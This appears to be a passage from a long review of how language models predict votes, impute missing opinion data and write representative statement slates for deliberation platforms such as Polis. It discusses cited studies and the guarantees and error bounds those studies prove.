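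The plausible range also has a weakness, because Lequeu and colleagues calculate it as though the people who voted on a statement were a random sample of all participants. For 6 approvals out of 20, the range is about 15% to 52%. In the example with two camps, the correct estimate of 14% would fall just outside this range, while the estimate from a method that assumed the same rate for everyone would fall inside it. Comparing predictions with hidden votes doesn't solve the problem, because people chose to cast those votes too.

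### The pilot by Polis and Anthropic

Small and his colleagues came from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, and from Anthropic, an AI developer that also used Polis to consult the public on a chatbot's rules. They ran their experiments mainly on a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which about 2,000 of the town's 65,000 residents took part. They gave a 170-billion-parameter base model up to 30 of a participant's most recent votes, with the text of each statement, and had it predict whether the participant would agree with the next statement.

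Small and colleagues found the predictions almost perfectly calibrated. For example, when the model predicted a 90% chance of agreement, participants agreed about 90% of the time. The model was at least 90% confident in most cases. The paper does not report overall accuracy, but these results imply at least about 70%, since more than half of the predictions were right about 90% of the time or more and the rest should be no worse than chance.

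This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that gave every participant the statement's average approval rate would also be well calibrated without using any information about individuals. If most Bowling Green statements were popular, that method's predictions might often be confident too. The pilot did not compare the model with any such method, so it is hard to tell how much the model had learned about each person. It also checked predictions only against votes that people had cast, so the question of who did not vote remains open.

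Small and colleagues say Polis could use predicted votes to decide which statements to show next, or to tell participants how well the software captures their position, though overconfident predictions could lead people to leave early. Their main concern is that a model will misrepresent groups whose opinions don't follow the usual ideological patterns. They suggest publishing real and predicted totals side by side, showing error margins, or leaving out low-confidence predictions.

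They argue that vote prediction should serve "only to amplify participants' voices, never to replace them", and they reject simulated participants on both ethical and performance grounds. They worry that replacing whole groups with simulations built by "a very different population" would be catastrophic for large-scale deliberation, and that people would lose faith in the process.

A simulated citizen who never took part is easy to classify as a replacement, but filling in a participant's missing votes is harder to classify. The average participant in the Future of Europe consultation voted on 16 of the 4,366 statements, so a completed table would hold about 265 predicted votes for every real one. Every row would belong to somebody who took part, but the predictions would dominate any total. The suggestion to publish both totals matters most in a case like this, because readers could see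 how much of the result came from the model.

### What surveys show about the same problem

Survey researchers were dealing with missing answers long before opinion platforms existed. Their standard method is multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values. The variation between the completed data sets shows how much uncertainty the missing answers add. A common version, predictive mean matching, finds respondents who answered the question and whose predicted answers are close to the nonrespondent's, then fills the gap with one of their actual answers.

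Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, built a method that uses a language model instead. Their data were the answers of 68,846 people to 3,699 questions from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their opinions since 1972. They reduced the answers to two options per question. Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, turns the text of each question into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The method also learns an embedding for each respondent and each year, and a small network combines all three to predict the answer. Kim and Lee call this fine-tuning in a broad sense, but they train only the parts they add to the language model.

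They hid answers in three ways and measured success by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen "agree" above a randomly chosen "disagree". Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

When the researchers hid scattered single answers, the method scored 0.868 and ordinary matrix factorisation 0.856, so the language model added very little in the situation most like a Polis statement with a fair number of votes. It helped more when they hid a question's answers for a whole year. The method then scored 0.862, factorisation 0.807 and multiple imputation 0.727, but another comparison in the same paper gives 0.829 for the method and 0.728 for factorisation, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The method's score fell to 0.701 when they hid a question altogether, which is the situation of every new statement on Polis.

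The drop looks worse when estimating what share of the public agrees. When the missing votes were scattered, 92% of the estimated shares fell within five percentage points of the real share, compared with only 17.5% for questions that were new to the method.

Kim and Lee also tried prompting GPT-4o with a respondent's demographic details and answers to the ten most related questions. This got 70% of the scattered missing answers right, against 79% for their own method. The two did about equally well on entirely new questions. A trend line fitted to each question separately was at least as good as the language-model method at predicting the public's average opinion in a given year, with an average error of 3.0 points against 3.8. However, a trend line needs at least two earlier surveys with the same question, and most questions in the survey appeared only once.

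In simulations, Kim and Lee's method also beat factorisation and multiple imputation when answers were missing not at random. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, object that such scores measure how well a method predicts individual answers, whereas researchers fill gaps to analyse the completed data. A method that always picks the most likely answer can score well and still make opinion look more uniform than it is.

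Their own test used 140 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. For each question they drew 500 respondents, deleted half of the answers, filled them in, and estimated how strongly the opinion is associated with political ideology. They compared this estimate with the one from all the respondents who had answered. Each method also gave a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The language-model rows below use gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, which was given either 100 similar respondents as examples or none.

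| Method | Error: completely at random | Error: at random | Error: not at random | Range contains true value (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out people with a missing answer | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.062 | 96%, 91%, 89% |
| Predictive mean matching | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.052 | 96%, 95%, 88% |
| Language model, 100 examples | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 91%, 88%, 88% |
| Language model, no examples | 0.045 | 0.064 | 0.049 | 76%, 65%, 78% |

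With 100 examples, the model's typical error was about the same as predictive mean matching's, with no statistically significant differences. Its ranges were narrower and missed the true value more often. They were among the least reliable in a survey about race in America and another about gender and leadership, while predictive mean matching's ranges were reliable on every topic. Each run took the model about 15 minutes on specialised hardware, compared with a few seconds on an ordinary computer for the statistical methods. Holtdirk and colleagues conclude that established multiple imputation remains the better default.

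This advice does not transfer directly to Polis. The survey data behind it had gaps in one question at a time and complete information about each respondent, whereas on Polis nearly everything is missing. Kim and Lee cite evidence that standard imputation does badly on very sparse data. Standard imputation seems sensible for something like the German tax debate, where more than half the cells are full, but factorisation, perhaps with help from embeddings, seems better for the large consultations.

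Leaving people out, the method in the first row of the table, did surprisingly well at estimating the slope of a line relating opinion to ideology. That slope can stay accurate even when the selection of opinions is biased, but the same bias distorts a total of approvals. If supporters are more likely to vote, leaving out the people who did not vote overstates support, as in the example with 20 viewers.

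A language model may have an advantage here because its training data contains information about public opinion from outside the table. When answers were missing not at random, every method that learned from the remaining answers reproduced their bias. Prompting without examples came closest to the true distribution of answers, although it estimated the slope poorly. Nobody can check the model's outside information against the missing answers, so Holtdirk and colleagues suggest using language models to construct alternative scenarios instead of the main estimate. An organiser could report that a statement has 30 approvals if non-voters resemble voters and 14 if a model's less favourable guess is right, and then ask more people.

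### Filling in nothing

Halpern and colleagues choose which statements to show each person, count only the votes people cast, and prove that the resulting slate is representative. They note that predicting the missing votes by collaborative filtering and then applying a voting rule would be unlikely to give a comparable guarantee.

Halpern and colleagues first show that counting each statement's approvals separately is not enough. Suppose a slate has two places, half of the participants approve only statement 1, and the other half approve both 2 and 3. All three statements have 50% approval. A representative slate must include statement 1, but the platform can identify it only by asking the same people about at least two of the three. With 1,719 statements, there are almost 1.5 million pairs. Someone who votes on 20 statements covers 190 pairs, so covering every pair once would take at least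 7,700 people. Larger slates can require asking the same people about larger combinations of statements. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for a large enough slate, the number of participants needed may grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements if the platform decides in advance which statements each person will see.

Their solution lets earlier votes decide what later participants see. The platform starts with any slate and shows each new participant the whole slate along with a few other statements. It scores the slate with the weights of Sweden's old election rule, so each participant adds 1 point for the first statement they approve on the slate, half a point for the second, and so on. When another statement would raise the average score enough, the platform adds it and removes the one whose loss lowers the score least. It stops once no addition would raise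 the average by 1/*k* or more.

This rule protects any bloc of at least *n/k* participants who approve a common statement but nothing on the slate. Adding that statement would give each of them a full point, which would raise the average over all *n* participants by at least 1/*k*. So if no addition can raise the average that much, no such bloc exists. In the example with 100 participants and five places, the platform would keep showing the disputed statement to randomly chosen people until it was clear whether adding it would raise the average by a fifth of a point, and it would not need to assume anything about the 80.

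For 1,719 statements, a slate of five, 20 votes per participant and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem of Halpern and colleagues requires about 43 billion participants. Protecting only groups of at least twice the usual size lowers this to about 126 million. These are worst-case figures, and the practical case for the method depends on experiments. Halpern and colleagues simulated it on the 13 Polis conversations, with between 87 and 1,000 participants each and slates of five, seven and ten. A refined version, which shows promising statements more often and reuses earlier votes, produced a slate that met their test of representation in 83% of runs and came reasonably close in the rest. Picking the most approved statements failed the test 38% of the time, even with access to every vote.

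These simulations required knowing how everyone would vote on everything, so the missing votes were filled in by matrix factorisation. This step would be unnecessary with real participants, but the results depend on its assumptions. The completed table is probably more regular than real opinion, which may make the task easier than in a live conversation.

The proof also assumes that each new participant is a random draw from the population. A platform can remove the bias from its own routing by controlling which statements each person sees, but it cannot make people stay and vote, or bring in those who never visit the site. The guarantee does not cover statements submitted late unless enough people still vote on them, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a deadline for submissions, which some Polis conversations have already used.

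## Writing the statements with a language model

Even a complete table of votes contains only the statements that people posted. Better statements have to come from the generative query, which is much harder to carry out than a prediction. Fish and colleagues first tried a single prompt that summarised every participant's views and asked a language model for the statement whose *r*-th highest rating would be greatest.

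The main fault was that changing *r* hardly changed the statement. If a query for the best 20 supporters returns much the same text as a query for all 100 participants, every round produces a statement aimed at everyone, and the slate cannot be proportional. Some early outputs also took no position and only described abortion as a sensitive and controversial topic. Boehmer and colleagues, who worked with a later version of the same kind of model, found that answers can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and that models rate short, generic statements too favourably. A model can therefore introduce blandness both when it writes the candidates and when it scores them.

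Fish and colleagues attributed the trouble to the query combining two tasks: finding *r* people who could agree on a statement, and writing a statement that satisfies even the least satisfied of them. When they asked the model to do both in sequence, it wrote good statements but chose the people badly. Boehmer and colleagues found the same weakness, and both teams eventually used ordinary clustering software to choose the people.

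### Splitting the task

Fish and colleagues describe the repaired version in an August 2024 study, which used GPT-4o and asked 100 US residents about abortion policy. The model first summarises each participant's most important points, the details they gave and any relevant background. Fish and colleagues originally used the summaries to fit everyone into one prompt. They kept them after prompt length limits grew, partly because the summaries may reduce the influence of each person's writing style. The summaries leave out the participants' ratings of example statements so that the new statements do not become too similar to the examples.

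The program then picks 50 points at random from all the summaries, and the model rates from 1 to 7 how well each point fits each participant's opinion. Each participant is represented by their 50 ratings, so the program can measure how close any two participants are.

With 100 participants and five places, the program first divides everybody into five clusters of 20. It also picks four people at random and groups each with their nearest neighbours, forming two groups of five and two of ten. Members of a small group tend to have more in common, so a statement for them can be more specific. The model writes one statement for each of the nine groups. Its instructions are to list the shared views and the disagreements, decide what to do about each, leave out anything on which members fundamentally disagree, and then write in the first person as an imaginary new participant.

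Finally, the model predicts how every remaining participant would rate each candidate, and the program keeps the candidate whose twentieth-highest predicted rating is greatest. The repair works because *r* is now applied through a simple count. Losing candidates stay available for later rounds, and two of the five statements on the final abortion slate had been written in an earlier round. Producing a whole slate requires generating about 35 statements.

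Three of those five statements say almost the same thing, that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision. Another says it should be illegal in most cases. The last says it should be allowed when the mother's life is in danger and in early cases of rape or incest, and calls for more education to prevent unwanted pregnancies. About 60 of the 100 participants had given their highest rating to one of two example statements in favour of legal abortion, so giving that view three of the five places is roughly proportional, but it leaves less room for other views. Around eight participants preferred legality in the first trimester only, and no statement on the slate says that.

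### Tests scored by prediction

To test the writing step, Fish and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and had the model write statements for each group. They scored these statements, and the ones the four members had written about their own views, by the lowest rating each would get from anyone in the group. A single generated statement scored higher than all four members' own statements in 61.1% of groups, and the best of four generated statements did so in 79.0%.

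If the model wrote no better than the participants, a single model statement would win 20% of the time, because it would be one of five. The best of four would win 50% of the time, because the model would have written half of the eight competing statements. So the 79.0% should be compared with 50%. The competition was also fairly weak, since the participants had been asked to state their own position, not to write something that three strangers could accept.

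Fish and colleagues also tested how to choose the people a statement is written for. They took 50 random sets of 80 participants and looked for the statement whose twentieth-highest rating was highest, as the second round of a five-statement slate requires. Writing for one group of ten neighbours gave a nearly perfect score about half the time, but sometimes a poor one. Writing for four such groups and keeping the best statement almost always gave a score close to the maximum.

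All of these scores are predictions, because the participants never saw the generated statements. On the example statements, which participants did rate, the predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. The same predictor was used both to choose the best of the four candidates and to determine that it won. A statement that the predictor overrates is more likely to be chosen and to win, so the 79.0% is probably somewhat too high. The 61.1% involves no such selection, but it would still be too high if GPT-4o favours text in its own style.

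### PROSE

Boehmer and colleagues implemented their version of the method, which limits total length, as the Proportional Slate Engine (PROSE). PROSE uses GPT-4o for both kinds of query.

With 80 participants and 160 words, a statement needs one supporter for every two words. PROSE starts by counting people as supporters only if their predicted rating of the statement is very high. For each of a series of lengths, from 80 words down to two, it writes candidates for several clusters and keeps the one with the most supporters. If that candidate has enough supporters for its length, PROSE adds it to the slate and removes those people from the pool. When no statement qualifies, PROSE lowers the required rating and tries again.

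To counter the model's bias toward generic text, PROSE uses two scores from 1 to 6, one for how much the person would agree with a statement and one for how much of the detail in the person's text the statement covers. A statement with no specific detail loses one point from its agreement score, and one with full detail loses nothing.

Boehmer and colleagues tried PROSE on three sets of 80 online drug reviews, two about a birth control pill and one about a weight-loss drug. They sampled the reviews to include plenty of both good and bad ones, since over 70% of the original weight-loss reviews gave the drug 9 or 10 out of 10. The fourth data set came from the Polis conversation in Bowling Green about improving the city. They selected 41 people whose suggestions overlapped and set a limit of 164 words.

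Four methods served as comparisons. One dropped the length limit and produced five statements of any length. Another grouped people by the similarity of their texts and wrote one statement per group. The other two were single prompts that asked for a proportional slate, one with the participants' texts and one without. GPT-4o, given a different prompt that had it reason step by step, rated from 1 to 6 how well each person's assigned statement captured their view. The table gives the mean rating and, in brackets, the share of 100 sampled statements that would have given some bloc a valid complaint.

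| Method | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| One statement per cluster | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| One prompt with participants' texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
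| One prompt with the topic only | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE came first on every dataset. On the weight-loss drug, its lead over the five long statements and over the prompt containing only the topic was not statistically significant. Oddly, the topic-only prompt did better there than the same prompt with all the reviews, perhaps because the model's training data already included what people tend to say about such a drug.

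The complaint figures probably favour PROSE, because PROSE wrote the 100 statements itself and rejected most of them during its run. The ratings favour the two single-prompt slates, because those slates received the best possible assignment of people to statements under the final ratings. The same treatment would typically have raised PROSE's average by about 15%.

None of the people in the original data rated the generated statements, so the experiment depends on the second GPT-4o rater. Boehmer and colleagues checked this rater against real Polis votes. For 84% of the 51 people tested, it gave higher average scores to statements the person had voted for than to those they had voted against. PROSE's internal rater had the same success rate, and the two raters' results for individuals were only weakly correlated (0.13). Boehmer and colleagues take the weak correlation as a sign of independence,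 which is somewhat reassuring, but both raters use the same model and may make the same mistakes.

The slates are choppy and repetitive. Six of the 19 statements for Bowling Green are about traffic, and one of the birth control slates ends with the single word "Disappointing." The repetition arises because the search starts with a high required rating and then lowers it. A long statement may narrowly miss the support it needs at a high rating, after which a short one wins over part of the same group. When the required rating drops, too few of the long statement's supporters remain to justify its length. A developer consulting people on AI rules would need a much larger length allowance per person, or a higher minimum length, to get rules that include reasons. Each slate takes only 31 to 65 minutes to produce.

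### Systems that look for one common statement

Other systems try to write a single text for everybody. The 2022 system by Bakker and colleagues worked with groups of up to five people, who each wrote up to 200 words on a policy question. It generated 16 candidate statements, used models of the individual members to predict how each member would rate them, and returned the best. People preferred its statements to those of their peers, and Fish and colleagues compare the margin with that of their own system. On the measure they use, the 2022 system scored 78% and theirs 87.2%, but the first figure comes from ratings by real people and the second from predictions.

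The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, adds voting. A tuned language model writes 16 statements from the group members' opinions, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. After four such rounds, the members themselves rank the four winning statements, and the same rule picks the final one. Participants preferred the resulting statements to those written by human mediators, and their views moved closer together.

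In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object to the voting rule, the Schulze method, which always elects an option that beats every other one head to head. A bare majority can therefore override everyone else. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The Schulze method treats interchangeable options as one, so the insulting statement wins if 51% prefer it. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions did influence the winning texts, but that result is an average over their experiments and doesn't guarantee influence to any particular group.

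Chooi and colleagues propose a veto that grows with a group's size. If 5% of voters all prefer the 99 neutral statements to the insulting one, they can block it, because their share of the voters (5%) and the share of statements they prefer (99%) add up to more than 100%. A statement's score is the largest excess over 100% that any group can reach, and it measures how badly the statement fails as common ground. A score of 0 means that no group can block the statement, while a statement that 40% of voters rank last out of 100 scores at least 0.39.

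A simple procedure finds a statement with a low score. The organiser collects a random sample of statements, then asks randomly chosen voters, one after another, to strike out their least favourite of those left until one remains. The number of statements and voters required does not depend on the size of the population. The theorem guarantees an excess of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence for a sample of about 10,800 statements, but much smaller samples worked in simulations.

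### Choosing against generating

In those simulations, a language model played 100 voters, each with a detailed invented biography, and wrote one statement per voter on each of six political topics. The methods were given only 20 voters and 20 statements, and Chooi and colleagues scored their choices against all 100. They also had a GPT model write new common-ground statements from different amounts of information. These are the mean scores for two topics, first for voters of mixed views and then for conservatives only.

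| Method | Abortion, mixed | Trust in institutions, mixed | Abortion, conservative | Trust in institutions, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose by veto | 0.0008 | 0.0014 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 |
| Choose at random | 0.0609 | 0.0072 | 0.1751 | 0.0330 |
| Generate from the topic alone | 0.0103 | 0.0200 | 0.2775 | 0.0220 |
| Generate from the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0238 | 0.2313 | 0.0305 |
| Generate from statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0095 | 0.1980 | 0.0048 |
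| Generate from the voters' biographies | 0.0030 | 0.0105 | 0.1065 | 0.0010 |

Choosing by veto did best on every topic, as expected, because the score measures exactly what the veto procedure is designed to achieve. Borda count, a fairer comparison, did better than all the generated statements on five of the six topics, but on abortion it scored 0.0075, worse than three of the four generation methods. For mixed groups the differences are small, and most of the generated statements would count as good common ground.

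Generated statements worked less well for conservative voters, mainly on abortion. On that topic, three of the four ways of generating statements did worse than picking an existing statement at random, and even generating from the biographies gave a score of 0.1065. Chooi and colleagues had expected this because developers tune their models towards the general population. Their results are consistent with that explanation but don't rule out others. On trust in institutions, however, generating from the biographies worked better for conservatives than for the mixed group.

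No real people voted in the study, and a language model also wrote the "existing" statements, each in the voice of one voter. The study therefore compares a pool of statements, each written for one person, with a text written for everybody, rather than human writing with machine writing. The pool did slightly better on common ground and much better when the group's views were far from the model's default.

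### When to produce a slate and when a single text

A slate suits a developer who wants to know what the public thinks before drafting anything, because drafters can see from contradictions between its statements where they will have to disappoint some people. A slate could also serve a product that offers several settings, with each statement as the starting point for one setting.

A default that applies to every user has to be a single rule. The usual way of writing consensus statements has a model leave out whatever people fundamentally disagree on, and that is often the point on which a chatbot needs an instruction. For example, participants might all accept that a chatbot should be careful with medical questions but disagree on whether it should suggest a dose. The consensus statement would mention care but not doses, and the developer would have to decide about doses alone. It seems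 better to collect complete rules, some written by participants and some by a model for different clusters, and let people strike out the ones they find worst.

How much a group can veto then depends heavily on the mix of rules in the pool, and so on who fills it. Suppose 20% of participants want a strict rule. They can block every permissive rule if strict rules make up more than 80% of the pool, but none if strict rules make up only 10% and the group agrees on nothing else. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing a source of statements that voters would broadly accept. In their experiments, each voter contributed one statement, so each opinion's share of the pool matched its share of the voters.

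## How prediction errors weaken the guarantee

With perfect answers to its queries, Process 1 returns a slate that gives no bloc a valid complaint, not even one based on a statement nobody has written. A single wrong prediction can break this guarantee.

In the example with six participants and statements A, B and C, a single wrong prediction can make the slate violate BJR. Suppose the model predicts 17 of the 18 ratings correctly but puts participant 6's rating of B at 2 instead of 4. The first round still picks A and sets participants 1, 2 and 3 aside. Among the other three, the third-highest predicted rating is 2 for B and 3 for C, so the process picks C. Participants 4, 5 and 6 get a statement they rate 3, although they rate B at 5, 5 and 4. The slate violates BJR because these three are half of the participants, which is enough for one of the two places, and they all rate B at 4 or higher.

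### A theorem for imperfect answers

Boehmer and colleagues prove what survives when the answers are only roughly right. Their generative query differs a little from the one in Process 1. It specifies a group, a rating level ℓ and a word limit *x*, and the model should return the statement of at most *x* words that the most people in the group would rate ℓ or higher. Four numbers describe how far the answers can be from perfect:

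- β is the largest gap between any predicted rating and the true rating.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the best possible number of supporters that the generated statement wins.
- δ is how far below ℓ those supporters may rate it.
- μ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the word limit within which the model really searches. Boehmer and colleagues added it because GPT-4o often wrote much less than the limit allowed.

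Suppose the limit is 40 words, the level is 5, γ and μ are both 0.85, and δ is 1. If the best statement of up to 34 words would get a 5 or higher from 30 people, the model must return a statement that at least 26 people would rate 4 or higher.

Prediction errors weaken the guarantee in two ways. A complaint counts only if the bloc is at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size and every member rates their assigned statement more than 2β + δ below the common threshold θ. With 100 participants and a limit of 100 words, a bloc normally needs 20 members to claim a 20-word statement. If β and δ are both 1 and γ and μ are both 0.85, it needs 28. If those 28 people would all rate some 20-word statement at 6, the theorem ensures only that at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate 3 or higher.

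The procedure behind the theorem is a more thorough version of PROSE. Like PROSE, it counts people as supporters if their predicted rating reaches the current level, and moves down a level when no statement has enough supporters for its length. But at each level it tries every word limit and uses the model to generate statements aimed at that level and at every higher one. When it adds a statement, it sets aside only as many supporters as the statement's length requires, choosing those with the highest predicted ratings.

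Suppose the members of a bloc of the enlarged size all rate some statement of *c* words at θ or higher, and all of them are still waiting when the procedure reaches level θ − β − δ. One query at that level asks for a statement at level θ with a limit of *c*/μ words. The bloc's own statement is short enough for the model to consider, so the model must return a statement that enough people really rate at θ − δ or higher. Their predicted ratings can be at most β too low, so they all count as supporters at the current level, and their combined share of the word budget covers *c*/μ words. The procedure therefore cannot move down another level while the whole bloc is waiting. The first member to leave has a predicted rating of at least θ − β − δ for the statement they are assigned. That prediction can be at most β too high, so the true rating is at least θ − 2β − δ.

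The prediction error counts twice because an underestimate can keep a good statement off the slate and because an overestimate can give someone a statement they dislike.

The queries at higher levels are essential. Querying only for statements aimed at the current level would take fewer queries, but the model might then write a good statement whose ratings the predictor underestimates, so that nobody counts as a supporter. When the level drops, the model may write a different statement, and the same thing can happen again. Boehmer and colleagues point out that everyone could end up with a statement they give the lowest possible rating.

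### How much the bound promises

Nobody needs to know the size of the prediction errors to run the procedure, but anyone who wants to rely on its guarantee does. Fish and colleagues report that GPT-4o's predictions for the abortion survey were off by an average of 0.93 on the scale from 0 to 6. The theorem depends on the largest error, which must be bigger than that. Even if the largest error were 0.93 and the model wrote perfect statements, people who would rate an unwritten statement at 6 ("exceptionally") would have a valid complaint only if they all rated their own statement at 4 ("very well") or lower. If the largest error were 2, they would all have to rate it at 1 ("poorly") or lower. If it were 3, nobody could have a valid complaint, because no rating is below 0, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

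Nobody can measure γ or δ either, because that would require knowing the best possible statement. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how each error affects the slate than for certifying a particular slate.

A better procedure would not strengthen the guarantee much. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can reduce the allowance of 2β + δ. Suppose β is 1 and the predictor returns 2 for every statement, whether the person's true rating is 1 or 3. No procedure can then tell the statements apart, so it may choose a slate that an entire bloc rates 1 although the bloc would rate another statement 3. There is a little more room to reduce the allowance for bloc size. For a slate of five statements with γ = 0.7 and no error in length, the theorem protects blocs at least 43% larger than usual, and no procedure can protect those only 11% larger. Boehmer and colleagues can close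 this gap when all statements count as equally long, but their method requires knowing γ and μ in advance.

Kraiczy and colleagues have a similar result for their chatbot that consults simulated people. They represent people and answers as directions in space, so a smaller angle between a person and an answer means a better fit. The result depends on two errors. The first, α, is the largest angle between a person's view and the answer their simulation gives. The second, η, is the largest angle between that answer and the direction predicted for it. Suppose everyone in a large enough group is within 20 degrees of some answer that isn't on the slate. With perfect simulations and predictions, the slate must contain a number of answers in proportion to the group's size, each within 20 degrees of at least one member. With errors, the limit is 20 + 2α + 4η degrees. If α is 10 and η is 5, the limit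 is 60 degrees, and the guaranteed rating falls from 0.94 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Kraiczy and colleagues could measure η, but not α, which depends on what real people think.

### Typical errors and worst-case errors

Worst-case bounds can be much too pessimistic, so Boehmer and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew every true rating. Each of 60 simulated participants had a random position from 1 to 5 on each of five issues. A statement took positions on some of the issues, and its length was the number of issues it covered. The statements in a slate could have a combined length of at most 15. Participants gained up to 2.5 points for each issue on which a statement matched their view and lost up to 1.5 for a position at the opposite extreme.

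The table below gives results for the full procedure over 100 simulated groups. With random errors, each prediction was off by a random whole number between −β and β, and the generated statement was a random one that met the accuracy condition. With worst-case errors, each prediction was too high or too low by the full β, and the generated statement was one of the worst the condition allowed.

| Size of errors | Slates with a valid complaint, random errors | Slates with a valid complaint, worst-case errors | Average rating of own statement, random errors | Average rating of own statement, worst-case errors |
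|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| β = δ = 1, γ = μ = 0.85 | 45 | 68 | 4.26 | 4.01 |
| β = δ = 2, γ = μ = 0.7 | 100 | 100 | 3.44 | 2.73 |
| β = δ = 3, γ = μ = 0.55 | 100 | 100 | 2.95 | 2.46 |

Ratings on this scale can run from −7.5 to 12.5, so an error of one point is small. Even so, errors of that size caused nearly half of the slates to violate exact BJR. The violations were much milder than Boehmer and colleagues' theorem allows, and participants' average rating of the statement assigned to them hardly fell. So a slate can fail BJR and still suit most people fairly well.

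The cheaper version did worse than the full procedure, with 65 failures instead of 45 at the first level of random errors. Under the largest worst-case errors, participants rated their statements 0.88 on average, compared with 2.46 for the full procedure. A third version, which could add only statements covering all five issues, failed for 31 groups even without errors.

The simulated opinions were completely random, whereas real opinions cluster, so these failure rates don't apply to a real consultation. All four errors also grew together in the table, so it doesn't show how much the prediction errors contributed to the failures.

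### Which errors do damage

Some prediction errors don't change the slate. If the model predicts every rating one point too high, Process 1 picks the same statements and assigns them to the same people as it would with perfect predictions, because it uses only the order of the ratings. Under the theorem, the shift still counts as β = 1, which allows a shortfall of 2.

In the six-person example, B would still win the second round if the model put all of participant 6's ratings two points too low, because B would score 2 and C would score 1. The error that spoiled the slate was the same size but affected only one statement, which changed how B compared with C.

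Errors that vary at random from person to person do limited harm in large groups, because they partly cancel out. Suppose 30% of participants support a statement, and each prediction has a 10% chance of putting the person on the wrong side of the line between supporting it and not. Predicted support then averages 34%, made up of 27% who are real supporters and 7% who are not. With 100 participants, the figure typically varies by about 3 percentage points around that average, which may be enough to put the wrong statement first. With 10,000 participants, it varies by about 0.3 points. The overestimate of 4 points remains, but if the chance of error is 10% for every statement, the predicted share averages 10% plus four fifths of the true share, so the statement with the most real support still comes first. This formula no longer holds if many people are close to the line on one statement and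 few are on another, because the former then gains more false supporters.

Random errors also assign some people to the wrong statement. In this example, about one in five predicted supporters doesn't actually support the statement. If the process picked 20 people from this group, about four would get a statement they don't support, and over five rounds that could add up to 20 people, the size of a bloc. But they have a valid complaint only if they all agree on a better statement, and random errors are likely to affect people with many different opinions.

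Small blocs have less protection because they have fewer prediction errors to cancel one another out. Kraiczy and colleagues tested their method with slates of three to ten answers. Slates chosen after querying every simulation always met the researchers' standard, but those chosen from predicted answers met it less often as the slate grew. The researchers suspect this is because a longer slate must represent smaller groups, whose representation depends more on each prediction. An organiser who lengthens the slate to capture finer differences of opinion may therefore also need better predictions.

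The most dangerous errors affect one statement for many people at once. Suppose the model overrates C by 1.5 points for all six participants. A still wins the first round, by 5 to 4.5, but C beats B in the second by 4.5 to 4, and the slate again violates BJR. Adding participants does not cancel out such an error. Language models tend to rate short, generic statements too highly, an error of this kind that consistently favours statements like C. An error may also be confined to one group, in which case an entire bloc can lose its place on the slate.

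### Why the winning statement tends to be overrated

In each round, the process picks the candidate with the best predicted score. A candidate can come first because people would rate it highly or because the model has overrated it, so winners are more likely than other candidates to be overrated. This happens even if the model's predictions are right on average across all candidates.

Suppose there are nine equally good candidates, about as many as Fish and colleagues had in the first round of their abortion study, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the winner's score will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error, or about 1.0 with four candidates. The slate is no worse for this, since any of the candidates would have been just as good, but it looks better than it is.

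The slate gets worse when prediction errors rank a worse candidate above a better one. Suppose one candidate has a true score of 4, another has a true score of 3, and the errors have a standard deviation of one point. The better candidate ranks first 76% of the time. Against eight candidates with a true score of 3, it ranks first only about 36% of the time. Writing more candidates therefore helps when it brings in better statements, but otherwise it hurts by giving the model more chances to overrate a mediocre one.

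An error of one point in the score is realistic only if the model misjudges a statement for many people at once. The score is the twentieth-highest predicted rating among up to 100 people, so errors that vary from person to person affect it much less.

Evaluating the finished slate with a different predictor can remove part of the exaggeration. Boehmer and colleagues did this because PROSE chooses statements that do well on its own predictor, so scoring it with that predictor would have favoured it. A second predictor helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. In their check against Polis votes, each of the two predictors failed for eight of the 51 people, meaning it did not give higher average scores to the statements the person had voted for. Both failed for four people, whereas about one would be expected if the failures were unrelated. The numbers are small, but two prompts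 to the same model seem to share some mistakes.

### What to measure instead of average error

In the six-person example, mispredicting participant 6's rating of B was enough to violate BJR, although the average error over the 18 predictions was only 0.11 points, about an eighth of GPT-4o's 0.93. Predicting all of participant 6's ratings two points too low triples the average error to 0.33 but leaves the slate unchanged. The average error alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a slate satisfies BJR.

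The order of the predicted ratings matters more than their exact size. Fish and colleagues compared pairs of predictions whose true ratings differed, and GPT-4o put 86.7% of them in the right order. For pairs about the same statement, where the order determines who counts as a supporter, it got 83.3% right. But these figures are averages, and most pairs don't affect the slate. The single mistake in the six-person example leaves about 95% of such pairs in the right order.

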